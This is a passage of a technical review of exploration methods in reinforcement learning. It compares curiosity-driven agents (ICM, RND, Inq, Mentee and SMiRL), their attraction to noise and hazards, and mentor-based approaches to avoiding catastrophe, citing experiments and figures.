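BayesExp, as described by Leike (2016) in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares the largest information gain it can expect with a threshold that shrinks towards zero. If the gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off of 1%, that is 459 steps. If the gain is below the threshold, the agent takes one step towards reward and compares again. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, stresses that BayesExp explores infinitely often and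 that asymptotic optimality requires this. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe this exploration as something added to a Bayesian reward-maximiser to guarantee asymptotic optimality.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, decides at random whether to explore. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, including those it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, and takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

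ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain of the expedition }

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2 and each step of a three-step expedition to 1/36. Inq draws again at every step, so the chance of drawing all three steps in a row is at most 1 in 46,656.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal assumes that the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite. The total information the agent can expect to gain is then also finite, so its probability of exploring must go to zero. As this happens, the agent's predictions over any fixed number of steps become accurate for every course of action, and it can pick the best one.

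An agent can keep exploring forever even if its probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. On average, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps and about 28 times in its first trillion, and the number grows without limit.

An agent of this kind loses interest in noise, but it has no such reason to ignore the stairs. Before the first fall, the candidate environments differ in what lies beyond the edge, and a fall would show which of them are wrong. Cohen and colleagues note that BayesExp and Inq both satisfy the Try Everything lemma, even in environments that contain a heaven.

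### How far the theorem reaches

The proof does not depend on why the agent explores. Thompson sampling, a third method proven to be weakly optimal, gives no bonus for error, novelty or information. It picks one candidate environment at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if that candidate were true. The theorem still applies to it, because the danger comes from requiring an agent to eventually do well in every possible world, and any agent that meets this requirement faces that danger.

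The theorem may not apply to an agent that seeks raw prediction error. If the agent stays in front of a random screen forever, its task reward doesn't approach the best possible, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may never go near the stairs.

The theorem also doesn't give the probability of disaster within a fixed period, such as a machine's ten-year working life, because n in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is the number of attempts, not steps. An agent that made an attempt with probability 1/t at step t would need a number of steps with more than 2,000 digits to reach an expected 5,000 attempts. Another agent with the same guarantee could destroy itself on its first step.

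No program that someone could run satisfies the strong version exactly, either. According to the 2019 paper, no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and Inq is not computable. Working versions approximate the agent and consider only a small class of environments, such as grids of a known size. If that class contains no world in which a fourth press of the switch leads to heaven, the agent has no reason to press it a fourth time. Cohen and colleagues answer that an advanced agent in the real world could not exclude any computable environment in advance, so they don't expect the difficulty to disappear as AI improves. That expectation is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

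Agents that give up the guarantee escape the theorem. AIXI, an idealised agent that simply maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may at some point stop exploring because the likely gain no longer justifies the cost. Cohen and colleagues show how with a smaller example. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it never starts paying. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and "from the very first step" a probability of 1/4, and it uses γ = 0.9. Choosing A forever has a value of 0.5. Trying B once at the start, and returning to A if it pays nothing, has a value of

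0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

so the trial is worthwhile. Suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and again gets nothing. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and a further trial is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.9 · 0.5 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent stays with A for good. If B started giving rewards at step 200, the agent would never find out. Asymptotic optimality rules out this loss, but accepting it allows an agent to leave a dangerous action alone. That doesn't make the agent safe. The same calculation led it to try B at the start, and if B had been fatal, that trial would have killed the agent.

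### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. Whenever it explores, a mentor chooses the action. The mentor can be a person or another program. Mentee keeps probabilities for candidate environments and also for candidate mentor policies, and works out how much it would learn about both if the mentor acted for the next m steps. It hands control to the mentor with probability

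β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · expected information gain }

where the sum runs over every length m and, as with Inq, over starting points up to m − 1 steps back. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its present beliefs. In Inq, information gain determines where the agent goes. In Mentee, it determines only when the agent asks for help.

With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better. The proof again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain, which the agent would exceed if its probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level. When little remains to be learned from the mentor, Mentee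 can accurately predict what each policy would earn, and it switches if its own would earn less. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted.

The test took place on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. The agents used an approximate planner that looked six steps ahead. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on 0.067 ± 0.025 of its steps, about one in 15. The other three agents explored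 until they fell into traps.

Those three agents explored despite giving every unseen cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, since they began by treating empty space, a wall, a dispenser and a trap as equally likely in each cell. In the 2019 tests, on grids without traps, Inq had done about as well as BayesExp on both grid sizes and better than Thompson sampling on the larger one. The same exploration was disastrous once there were traps. The comparison favors Mentee, because only it had a mentor that knew where every trap was. The result shows that Mentee can use a safe but aimless mentor, but it does not show what happens when the mentor makes mistakes.

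Mentee depends on the mentor far more for safety than for skill. Cohen and colleagues require a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the harm in question, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. They think it is even better to let the mentor block dangerous actions as they arise, provided the mentor can recognise them. But in complex environments, they argue, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if the agent began it.

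Even with a perfect mentor, Mentee can enter a trap, because it acts on its own beliefs while pursuing reward, and those beliefs may generalise poorly. The second guarantee doesn't rule this out, since it too compares values from the agent's present position. If Mentee were trapped at the foot of the stairs, the mentor would do no better than Mentee from there.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

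Later work on mentors tries to close that loophole. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores an agent by its probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, and defines regret as the mentor's probability minus the agent's. The agent sees what the mentor would do only when it asks, and the number of times it asks must grow sublinearly in T.

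Their first result is that, in the worst case, any such agent's regret goes to 1 as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 and never more than 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess and is wrong half the time, or about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then roughly 1 in 77,000.

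The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Second, an action that the mentor recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, with the difference in safety limited by the distance between the situations. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks for help when a situation is too far from those where it has received relevant advice, whereas an error-seeking agent would get a bonus for the unfamiliarity. Both the agent's regret and its rate of asking go to zero.

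The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1. It would be close to zero if the two were compared from the agent's current state. They prove that regret and the number of questions can both be sublinear in T in a world with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help, but only for finitely many states, where the agent can eventually ask about every state. Kosoy's agent can also approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent's performance approaches the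 mentor's.

The drawback of the 2025 result is the number of questions the agent may need to ask. Apart from constants and similar factors, this number grows as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Over a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. For n = 1,000, a modest number for a camera image, it allows a question at more than 99% of the steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation without error. They regard that as a major open problem. They suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

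All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent can do just as well without being careful. The 2024 paper therefore calls for a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

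## Experiments on attraction to noise

Asking a mentor for help protects an agent in unfamiliar situations where a mistake could do harm. Most experiments on error-seeking agents have studied a milder failure, in which the agent keeps returning to something random and learns nothing from it. In place of the flickering toy and the random screen from the earlier examples, these experiments use patches of white noise, televisions in simulated mazes, and game controls that sometimes repeat the last command.

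### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues published the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017. Its encoding is meant to keep whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as a car with another driver, and to drop everything else, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

1. An encoder turns the current view and the next one into two short lists of numbers, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁). In the experiments, each view consists of four grey images of 42 × 42 pixels, and each list has 288 numbers.
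2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Learning to guess well teaches the encoder what to keep.
3. A forward model, which is the agent's world model, predicts φ(sₜ₊₁) from φ(sₜ) and the action.
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as a reward:

reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(sₜ₊₁) − actual φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. All these networks train at the same time as the policy.

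The procedure does not fully achieve its designers' aim, because the encoding may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Burda and colleagues mention this weakness in their large-scale study. For example, a car with another driver may not help the inverse model infer the agent's own action, so training does not push the encoder to represent the car.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM against noise on their Doom map by starting the agent 270 steps from the vest and filling a fixed 40% of its view with white noise. ICM still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise. In a separate test, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers and none of those agents reached the vest, so ICM's success did not come merely from adding a fluctuating reward.

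This test shows that noise can drown out a useful error signal. But the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went, and the agent couldn't switch it on, so the test doesn't show that an agent will seek noise out.

### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues gave the agent that choice. They began with a simulated maze of nine rooms, in which the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or wait. The goal was in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

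Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried this with ICM's encoding and with an encoder whose random weights never changed. The television drastically slowed learning in both cases. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran for long enough, a less extreme result than the researchers' description of such a device as "an irresistible attraction" suggested.

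ICM's encoding had coped with white noise, but it probably struggled here because the agent now caused the noise. The inverse model has to detect changes in the picture to tell whether the agent changed the channel, which encourages the encoder to retain information about the picture. The next picture remains unpredictable, so the error stays high. Burda and colleagues point out that a perfect model's expected error reward for a random transition equals the transition's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. The agent therefore seeks the transitions with the most entropy.

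Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen this problem in their experiments on games. Across 48 Atari games, agents rewarded only for their prediction error outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games when they used the random encoder, and in 75% when they used ICM's. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers place new sights along the route to success, so an agent that looks for what it can't predict often makes progress. This is evidence in favour of error-seeking, but only in environments that people designed to reward curiosity.

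### Random network distillation and a trap in the controls

The same research group soon found the problem in a game and reported it in Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation (RND), the method mentioned earlier that uses a fixed random network.

1. The fixed network, called the target network, turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same list.
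3. The squared distance between the two lists is the agent's exploration bonus.
4. The predictor trains on the observations the agent has collected, so the bonus falls for observations like those it has already seen.

Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether the predictor would learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, which would eliminate the bonus. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not make the predictor accurate on digits it had hardly seen.

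They also built a comparison agent that differed from RND only in its prediction task. Its predictor used the current observation and action to predict the target network's output for the next observation, so the agent was error-seeking in the usual sense. The table gives the final average scores.

| Game | RND | Error in predicting consequences | No exploration bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
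| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

These scores date from 2018 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they are still useful for comparing rewards. In Venture, the agent scored nothing without the error reward and beat the average human with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the agent with the error reward scored less than a sixth as much as an agent without any bonus.

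When Burda and colleagues looked at what the agent was doing in Montezuma's Revenge, they found it moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game used sticky actions, which means that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Close to the edge of a room, the agent therefore can't know whether one more step will take it across. Suppose it crosses with probability p, and the encodings of the two possible views are a distance d apart. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two, and

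expected squared error = p(1 − p) · d²

Sticky actions cause uncertainty everywhere in the game, but in the middle of a room they only shift the character slightly, so d is small. At the border between two rooms, whether an action sticks can determine which room fills the screen. The error reward is therefore larger where randomness has large visible effects. RND gives no lasting bonus for the crossing, because both rooms soon become familiar.

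Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!. None of these games had an added television. The randomness came from sticky actions, which the experimenters added to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The standard Atari setup is nearly deterministic, as Pathak and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, and this may be why the large-scale study did not find the problem. Real motors slip and real controls respond late, so an agent outside a simulator would probably encounter this kind of randomness without anybody adding it.

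*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another such trap, this one built into the game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An ICM agent rewarded only for its own prediction error ended up constantly driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions.

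The trapped agent's score went up because a new bank sometimes appeared right on top of its car, even though the car covered much less of the maze. Game score can therefore make a trapped agent look like a good explorer, so comparisons that report only scores call for caution.

RND can also be attracted to noise if the noise rarely repeats. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. RND and ICM did better than methods that predict pixels when this action was unavailable, but both were distracted by it when it was added. RND's target network gives a fixed output for each photograph, but the predictor has to learn that output separately for each one. RND soon stops giving a bonus for a coin, which has only two faces, whereas a large collection of photographs keeps supplying unfamiliar images and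 can keep the bonus high for a very long time.

### Large errors in easy places

Designers sometimes use prediction error to choose what another agent should practise, expecting large errors to mark tasks that are difficult but still worth learning. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) tested this with a teacher, an agent that sets up environments for one or more students. The students learned from ordinary task rewards, and only the teacher sought prediction errors.

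The error also differed from those above in that it concerned future reward rather than the next observation. Each student had a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the student will collect from its current state onwards. One version of the teacher received a reward equal to the gap between this prediction and an estimate based on what the student went on to collect.

One test used a maze of 20 rooms without doors, in which the student earned reward for every moment it spent near a box. The maze was easy if the student started in the same room as the box and only had to walk over to it. It was hard if the student started in a different room that contained a ramp, because it then had to climb a wall and balance along the tops of the walls to reach the box. It was impossible if the student's room had neither a box nor a ramp. When the mazes were set up at random, about 7%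 were easy, 7% were hard and 86% were impossible.

The error-seeking teacher appeared to work at first, moving from easy mazes to hard ones and largely avoiding impossible ones. But its students did worse on hard mazes than students given mazes chosen uniformly at random. Kanitscheider and Edwards suspect, though they did not test this directly, that the teacher favoured hard mazes in which the simulated physics was so sensitive to small differences that the value function could hardly improve. If they are right, this is an example of the growing errors described earlier, in an environment with no random events.

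They then had a coin toss at the start of each episode decide whether the student would receive double the usual reward or none, which left the average unchanged. With this change, the teacher chose only easy mazes throughout training. Suppose the usual reward is 1 per step, and a student spends 100 steps near the box in an easy maze and 40 in a hard one. Its best forecasts of its reward are 100 and 40. Since it receives either 200 or 0 in the easy maze and either 80 or 0 in the hard one, those forecasts are off by 100 and 40. The error grows as the student improves because more reward depends on the coin.

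Error-seeking thus need not lead to difficult tasks at all. Here it led to the tasks that the student had already mastered.

A teacher whose reward was the disagreement between two value functions was far more robust to the random reward. It still moved from easy to hard mazes, and its students did about as well on hard mazes as they did without the random reward. When mazes were chosen uniformly at random, students facing the random reward learned no hard mazes.

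In another of their experiments, teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The most advanced skill was for the hiders to drag the ramps out of the seekers' reach. Agents reached this stage in every run with the error-seeking teacher, in 89% of runs with the value-disagreement teacher and in only 25% under uniform choice. Error-seeking was the most reliable option here, although it did worse than uniform choice in a different environment. Before choosing this reward, a designer would have to know how much of the error in an environment is reducible.

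### Remedies that compare several models

Pathak and colleagues proposed disagreement between models as a remedy in 2019. Their simplest test used pairs of images of handwritten digits, in which the model predicts the second image from the first. A 0 is always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good exploration reward should end up equal for both kinds of pair, because eventually there is nothing left to learn about either. Prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs, while disagreement among five models fell almost to zero for both kinds.

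Disagreement also did better than prediction error in the maze with the television, and the two did about equally well in the maze without it. Disagreement again did better in Atari games with sticky actions, although it started a little more slowly in Pong. Drawing varied predictions from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it took less computation than using five separate models, but did not work as well.

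In tests with objects it had never seen, a physical robot arm trained with disagreement touched something in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and only 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. These figures don't show how much of the gap between the two trained policies is due to the reward, because the training methods also differed. Disagreement doesn't depend on the actual next state, so the robot could calculate directly how to adjust its actions to increase it. The policy trained on prediction error had to rely on a much less efficient trial-and-error method. The figures also come from only 80 actions per policy.

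### Remedies that subtract the noise

Aleatoric mapping agents take the opposite approach and estimate the noise explicitly. The world model has two outputs, a prediction of the next state and a prediction σ² of how much the actual state will vary around it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train both by minimising

loss = error² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) · log σ²

The first term becomes smaller if the model claims a large σ², and the second term prevents it from claiming one everywhere. The agent's reward is

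reward = error² − η · σ²

averaged over all the numbers that describe the state. The two settings λ and η determine what happens at a source of pure noise. If the noise has variance v, the loss is smallest at σ² = v/λ, and the average reward is then v · (1 − η/λ). With λ = η = 1, as in the authors' test on digits, this is zero and the agent is indifferent to noise. For Mario and Space Invaders they used λ = 1 and η = 2, which gives −v. In those games, an agent with accurate estimates would lose reward by watching noise, so it has a reason to stay away.

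In a grid world of four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error visited far fewer places once this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders with the random photographs, the aleatoric mapping agent did much better than RND, ICM and pixel prediction. In Bank Heist it covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, as expected of an agent that had escaped the trap.

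The method depends on the estimate of σ². Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the subtraction may remove more than the noise, and that the estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an exploring agent needs it. If the model attributes errors there to noise when they come from a lack of training, the agent will avoid something it could have learned, and doubling η increases the effect of that mistake.

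### Remedies that reward a change in the model

Hidden-state curiosity rewards an agent when its beliefs about its situation change. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) uses a world model with latent variables, which the model infers rather than observes. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's beliefs about these variables before and after an observation.

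This differs slightly from the information gain described earlier, which concerns how the world works in general. Suppose one latent variable records which side of a fair coin is up. Before each look, the model gives both sides 50%, and afterwards it is certain. The divergence is then about 0.69 every time, so the agent could watch coin tosses forever. The method therefore resists noise only to the extent that the latent variables exclude it. Training encourages the model to exclude noise, because the free energy it minimises includes a penalty for the same shift in beliefs. But free energy is also lower when the model is more accurate, and keeping the noise can improve accuracy.

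Tinker and colleagues compared six types of agent in small T-shaped mazes, including one that expanded from a single T to a double and then a triple T. Random observations hindered the agents that sought prediction error, but agents with hidden-state curiosity were resilient. Agents explored best when they also received a reward for varying their actions. Hidden-state curiosity gives each observation its own reward. An earlier method based on the same theory measured changes in all the weights of a probabilistic network, which required a lot of computation. It produced only one value per training update, so it couldn't be used to identify which observations had been informative.

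In Learning Progress Monitoring, the method described earlier that Hou and colleagues published in September 2025, a second network predicts the previous world model's error. The agent stores its recent errors in a fixed-length queue and receives no exploration reward until the queue is full. At regular intervals, the world model retrains on the recorded experience and the second network on the queue. On a random screen, the same noise contributes to both the old and new errors, so it cancels on average and does not need to be estimated separately.

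The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new error. A fall in squared error from 0.4 to 0.1 gives a reward of about 1.39. If noise with a variance of 1 is added, the same learning reduces the error from 1.4 to 1.1, and the reward is only about 0.24. An agent using this method may therefore neglect things it could learn if noise partly hides them.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on noisy digits, in a 3D maze with 160 × 120 colour images, and on Atari games. They compared it with methods including ICM, RND, disagreement and aleatoric mapping. They report that their reward settled faster and that their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in Atari. *Curiosity-Critic* (April 2026) uses a simpler setting, a 30 × 30 grid with one random half.

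| Remedy | Separate estimate of the noise | What it needs besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| RND | No | A fixed target network and a predictor |
| Disagreement | No | Five world models instead of one |
| Aleatoric mapping | Yes | One world model with a second output |
| Hidden-state curiosity | No | A world model with latent variables |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | No | A world model, an error-forecasting network and a queue of past errors |

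RND takes little compute because it needs only one pass through its networks for each batch of observations. Disagreement takes more compute as the number of models grows. Kanitscheider and Edwards warn that even a second value network could take a lot of compute if the networks are large.

These experiments measured exploration, learning or game scores, and none penalized harm. The robot arm came closest to a situation where harm was possible. Pathak and colleagues used changes in the camera image to count how often an action touched an object, so knocking an object off the table counted as much as nudging it. They put objects back by hand when none remained in front of the robot.

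## Experiments on attraction to danger

Researchers can let agents approach hazards freely in video games and physics simulators, where losing a life or falling off a cliff damages nothing. Much of the evidence comes from ICM and RND, which researchers often group together as novelty-seeking methods. ICM agents are error-seeking in the usual sense, but RND rewards unfamiliar observations, so a result for RND alone is weaker evidence about error-seeking.

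### Skulls, laser gates and lost lives

Burda and colleagues plotted RND's bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. They matched 16 peaks in the bonus to events in the game. Four coincided with the loss of a life, eight with a narrow escape from an enemy, and the other four with difficult obstacles or the collection of an object. The largest peak came at the end, when the agent picked up the torch. The smaller peaks marked rare events that it had already experienced several times.

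Any route through 17 rooms of this game passes many enemies, so a high bonus at these moments doesn't show that the agent sought them out. Its later behaviour is stronger evidence that it did. Once the agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

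One suggested explanation for the attraction is that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience. But repeated jumping should make the skull familiar too, so this explanation works only if the other places within reach are even more familiar.

Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour only qualitatively. They do not report how often the agent jumped over the skull or how many lives it lost, and they do not compare it with an agent that received no bonus. An agent that jumps safely over the skull also stays alive, so the behaviour shows an attraction to hazards rather than to death.

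### Why the bonus continues after death

RND stops counting task rewards at "game over" but keeps counting the bonus into the next game. Burda and colleagues hold that a discovery is worth the same in either game. They tested this choice on agents that received only the bonus. Agents found more rooms when the bonus continued past "game over" than when it stopped there, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. When agents also received task rewards, a continuing bonus still led to more rooms but made little difference to the average score.

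The same choice may help explain when the skull-jumping begins. While the agent still expects task reward in the current game, it would lose that reward by dying. Once it has collected what it can, it loses only the time needed to get back to something interesting. This goes beyond Burda and colleagues' explanation. They compared rooms and scores, so their results don't show how many lives the agent loses because of a continuing bonus.

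### Robots at the edge of a cliff

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents on the opposite reward. They argue that most test environments barely change until the agent does something purposeful, so a search for novelty leads to useful skills there. The real world produces plenty of unexpected events by itself, and keeping things in order may be the harder task. Their agent, SMiRL (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), receives

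reward = log p(new state)

where p is the probability that a simple statistical model gives to the new state, based on the states seen so far in the same episode. In Tetris, for example, the model records how often each cell of the board has held a block. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11, and finding it full contributes log 0.1, or about −2.30. The agent therefore does best by keeping the board in its usual condition.

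The policy also receives the model's current parameters as input, so it can learn to accept some surprise now in return for less later. In the paper's example, a robot that builds a shelter first goes through unfamiliar states and then has steady conditions indoors.

The main comparisons used games and a simulated humanoid robot that moves in a flat, two-dimensional world.

| Task | What threatens the agent | Measure of failure |
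|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a 4 × 10 board | Blocks pile up to the top | Deaths |
| TakeCover and DefendTheLine, two Doom scenarios | Enemies throw fireballs | Hits by fireballs |
| Cliff | The robot starts at the edge in a random pose, sliding forward at 1 m/s | Episodes with a fall |
| Treadmill | A small platform moves backward at 1 m/s | Episodes with a fall |
| Pedestal | Random forces and thrown boxes push the robot | Episodes with a fall |

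Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM, RND and an agent trained directly on the task reward, averaging results over six random seeds for the games and 12 for the robot. In Tetris, SMiRL eventually played without dying, matching the agent trained on the task reward. ICM and RND kept creating new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs, while ICM and RND again got worse.

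On the cliff, SMiRL learned to brace the robot against the ground and steady it at the edge. It also reduced falls on the other two robot tasks. The novelty-seekers learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal and to roll around on the treadmill. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) attributes the jumping off the cliff and the rolling specifically to ICM, which seeks out its own prediction errors. ICM probably learned these behaviors because a fall sends the robot's limbs into irregular positions that are hard to predict, whereas a robot standing still soon becomes predictable.

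This is the clearest evidence that a reward for error can lead an agent into a fall, but the design favoured SMiRL. Berseth and colleagues selected environments that become disordered even if the agent does nothing, and in these tasks the predictable state is also the safe one. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. The experiment also shows what a reward for error encourages when nothing opposes it, since the novelty-seekers received no penalty for falling and jumping off the cliff was a good solution by the only measure they had.

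Another set of tests added the task reward, which in Tetris was −1 for each death. Existing exploration bonuses still generally made performance significantly worse in Tetris and TakeCover, while SMiRL's reward made learning faster. A penalty for failure therefore doesn't automatically cancel the effect of a novelty bonus, because that depends on how large the penalty is compared with the bonus.

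### Disorder without the agent's help

Berseth and colleagues also measured how unstable each game is, using the entropy of the states an agent visits, which is higher when those states are more varied. They compared RND and SMiRL with an agent that acts at random. They treat a negative sum in the last column as a sign that the environment is unstable.

| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
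|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | +1.2 | −7.3 | −6.1 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Carnival | +20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

For TakeCover, the paper's main table gives −1.2 as the difference in entropy between RND and random play, and −8.5 as the sum that includes this difference. But the appendix lists entropies of −4.7 for RND and −5.9 for random play, so the difference should be +1.2 and the sum −6.1.

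In the first three games, RND's states were barely more varied than those of an agent pressing buttons at random. These games are already so disordered that seeking novelty adds little variety. RND's poor results in Doom may therefore come from failing to protect itself rather than from seeking out fireballs. When an agent jumps off a cliff, by contrast, its own action causes the harm. The table omits the robot tasks, so it doesn't show how much the novelty-seekers in those tasks differed from random movement.

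The sum is a crude measure of instability. In Carnival it is close to zero only because two large effects cancel, with RND raising the entropy by 20.4 and SMiRL lowering it by 23.1. The separate columns are more informative about what each reward does.

### The value of starting again

The cliff result seems to contradict the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, in which curious agents avoided dying because death returned them to a familiar start. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As the agent hits more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full, predictable wall. The agent therefore earns more reward by staying alive.

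Curiosity also prolonged play in a version of Pong where one agent controlled both paddles. The rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. The study measured scores and episode lengths, but not deaths. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent scored less than an agent acting at random.

The value of restarting may explain why the two sets of results differ. By the earlier condition, a fatal action is favoured when the bonus for dying, plus the value of what follows, exceeds the value of staying alive. In Breakout, survival keeps producing new patterns, while death returns the agent to a wall it can already predict. On the cliff, survival means holding a pose that soon becomes predictable, while a fall is hard to predict and the next attempt starts from another random pose. The same error-seeking reward can therefore favour survival in one environment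 and self-destruction in the other. Neither study varied the restart while keeping the hazard the same, so this explanation remains untested.

In an appendix to SMiRL, Berseth and colleagues report that their surprise-minimising agent learned to end each episode of Doom as soon as possible, because that took it back to a familiar starting state. They had to make the player invulnerable during training by turning on "god mode". In Tetris, the agent could keep surprise low by quickly stacking every piece in the same tower until it lost. They therefore let the episode continue after each loss, clearing the board but keeping the record of past states, so that the agent had to learn to clear rows.

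A familiar restart discouraged the curious agents from dying but encouraged SMiRL to die, so SMiRL's good safety record in these games depended on the experimenters removing that incentive. The robot results depended less on how episodes were set up. When episodes had a fixed length and continued after a fall, SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, though it had difficulty learning the treadmill task.

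Outside a simulator, people have to reset a robot after it falls. If they put it back in a different position each time, a policy that seeks prediction errors can get more reward from falling.

### Staying where nothing happens

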